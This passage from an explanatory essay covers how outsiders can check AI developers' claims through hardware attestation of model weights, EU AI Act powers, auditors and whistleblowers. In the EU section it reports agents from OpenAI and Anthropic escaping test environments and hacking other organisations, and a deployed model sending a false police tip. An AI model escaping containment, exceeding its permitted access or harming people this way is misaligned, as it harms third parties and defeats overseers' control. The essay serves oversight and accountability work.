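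Reviews like this can also become outdated. Anderson and colleagues described servers that never store user data on a physical medium. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a persistent memory. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes it as a way to give assistants continuity across devices. The protections for stored memories need their own review.

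### Proving which model answered

The same hardware could settle many disputes about model substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an AI service in which a program inside secure hardware calculates the hash of the model's weights. The program has to be open source so that users can confirm what it does, but the weights can stay secret.

Anyone can download an open model's weights and calculate the hash they expect. For a closed model, users can check that the hash stays the same for a given model name. Even a slightly compressed copy would have a different hash, whereas black-box tests need hundreds of replies to find such a change and may still miss it.

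Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 processor:

| Measure | Requests at once | Ordinary hardware | Secure hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% slower |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% slower |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

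The last row matters most to companies because they serve many users at once. A provider with 1,000 processors would need only about 30 more to handle the same traffic. But frontier models run across many processors that constantly exchange data, and a test on one processor can't measure the overhead of protecting the connections between them.

A matching hash would show only that a closed model had not changed since the hash was first recorded. If the developer had from the first day served a weaker model than the one it described, the hash would still match. To connect the hash to published test results, an evaluator would have to record it when testing the model.

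A hash of the weights also wouldn't prove anything about safeguards. The same weights can behave very differently with another system prompt or without the filter that blocks dangerous requests. A developer could include the prompt and the filter in the attestation, but that would only prove they were in place, not that the filter worked. Users of a service like ChatGPT, which can switch models between messages, would also need an attestation for each reply.

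Attestation also depends on the hardware protecting its secret keys. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference note known attacks on the confidentiality of current hardware. In October 2025, for example, academics presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals don't have but an AI company that runs its own servers does. The company's attestations would therefore be more convincing if an independent party controlled the hardware.

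### What the European Commission can demand

A regulator can get access without the company adopting any new technology. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

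The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers risk fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, so their answers to its questions deserve more trust than a blog post.

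The first major test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

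Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption is sensible because a laboratory should be able to study a dangerous ability without treating every experiment as a product. The Act's preamble adds that a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

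One strong reply is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents that break into other organisations' computers are clearly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the companies' lawyers can answer that an escape is not a trial. A second strong reply, which may be better, is that many tests involve models already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so testing it then was not pre-release research.

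If the exemption is broad, the Commission may have no way to check a developer's claims about its most capable models until the developer sells them. If it is narrow, the Commission could ask which unreleased models staff use, what those models can reach on the internet and who approved that access. The public might still learn little from the answers, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

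### Auditors and employees

A contracted auditor can start before a regulator has any legal basis to act, and can see models that no customer has used. A developer could let an auditor compare an internal model with and without its safeguards, or try to steal a dummy copy of the weights. But the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what is in scope. NCC Group gave Google private reports of its findings and published a summary.

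An audit can still produce information that neither side expected. While preparing files for METR, for instance, Anthropic's staff found the transcripts that their search for past incidents had missed. An auditor is more useful if its contract lets it publish its conclusions without the company's approval and choose which records to sample.

Employees can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An auditor who requests the results of a safety test may not learn that managers ignored a warning or told staff to leave a model out of the records.

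EU law extends its protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission has a confidential channel for them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. Even with protection from dismissal, a whistleblower may struggle to find another job in a small industry. One person may also know only some of the facts. For example, a researcher who sees a training job running during a supposed pause may not know that managers had approved it as an exception. Documents, or accounts from several people, are much stronger evidence than one person's account.

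### From a teardown to an inspection

The table shows what each route could contribute to claims that outsiders can't test alone.

| Claim | Attestation | European Commission | Contracted auditor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain model answers customers | Strong evidence, if the developer adopts it | Routing records and access to the model | The same, within the contract | Messages about undisclosed switches |
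| An internal model has safeguards | Shows that a filter is installed | Test results, if the Act applies | Tests with the safeguards on and off | Exceptions and ignored warnings |
| Thieves could not easily steal the weights | Shows what software a server runs | Security records | Simulated break-ins | Known weaknesses and past breaches |
| Training stopped on certain dates | Covers only the machines included | Records of computing jobs, if the Act applies | Job records checked against electricity use | Whether colleagues' jobs continued |

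A pause in training is the hardest of these to prove because it is a claim about every machine a developer controls. Suppose a company provides perfect attestations that 95,000 of its 100,000 processors are not training anything. The other 5,000 could still be training a model, and so could machines rented from another company. To verify the pause, an inspector would need a complete inventory of the hardware, compiled from purchase records and cloud contracts, along with the attestations.

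A teardown can show inspectors where to start and help them ask precise questions, which are harder to answer vaguely than a request for "all information about undisclosed AI". After the NameTag finding, an authority could have given Meta the app's version number and the names of the three models, then asked which accounts had the feature switched on, where the faceprints came from and who approved putting the code in a public release. Unlike a journalist, an EU data-protection authority can order a company to provide information and can get access to its premises and equipment.

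Intercepted traffic can provide a lead in the same way. The Grok Build capture gave the time, size and destination of each upload. An inspector could look for those uploads in SpaceXAI's storage records, find out who had opened them and check whether the company had deleted every copy. No outsider could do this, but an inspector would have had little reason to check these records without the capture.

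Leads can reach the Commission in several ways. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint about the model's developer, and the Commission's panel of independent scientists can issue a formal alert about a serious risk. Anyone else can send evidence, though the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

Researchers who want an inspection also have to consider when to publish, because a company could move or delete internal records as quickly as Meta removed NameTag's code. If a researcher first gives an authority the saved app, its checksum and a record of the test, the authority can order the company to preserve its records before the finding becomes public. The public then has to wait, so the researcher should set a publication date that does not depend on the authority or the company.
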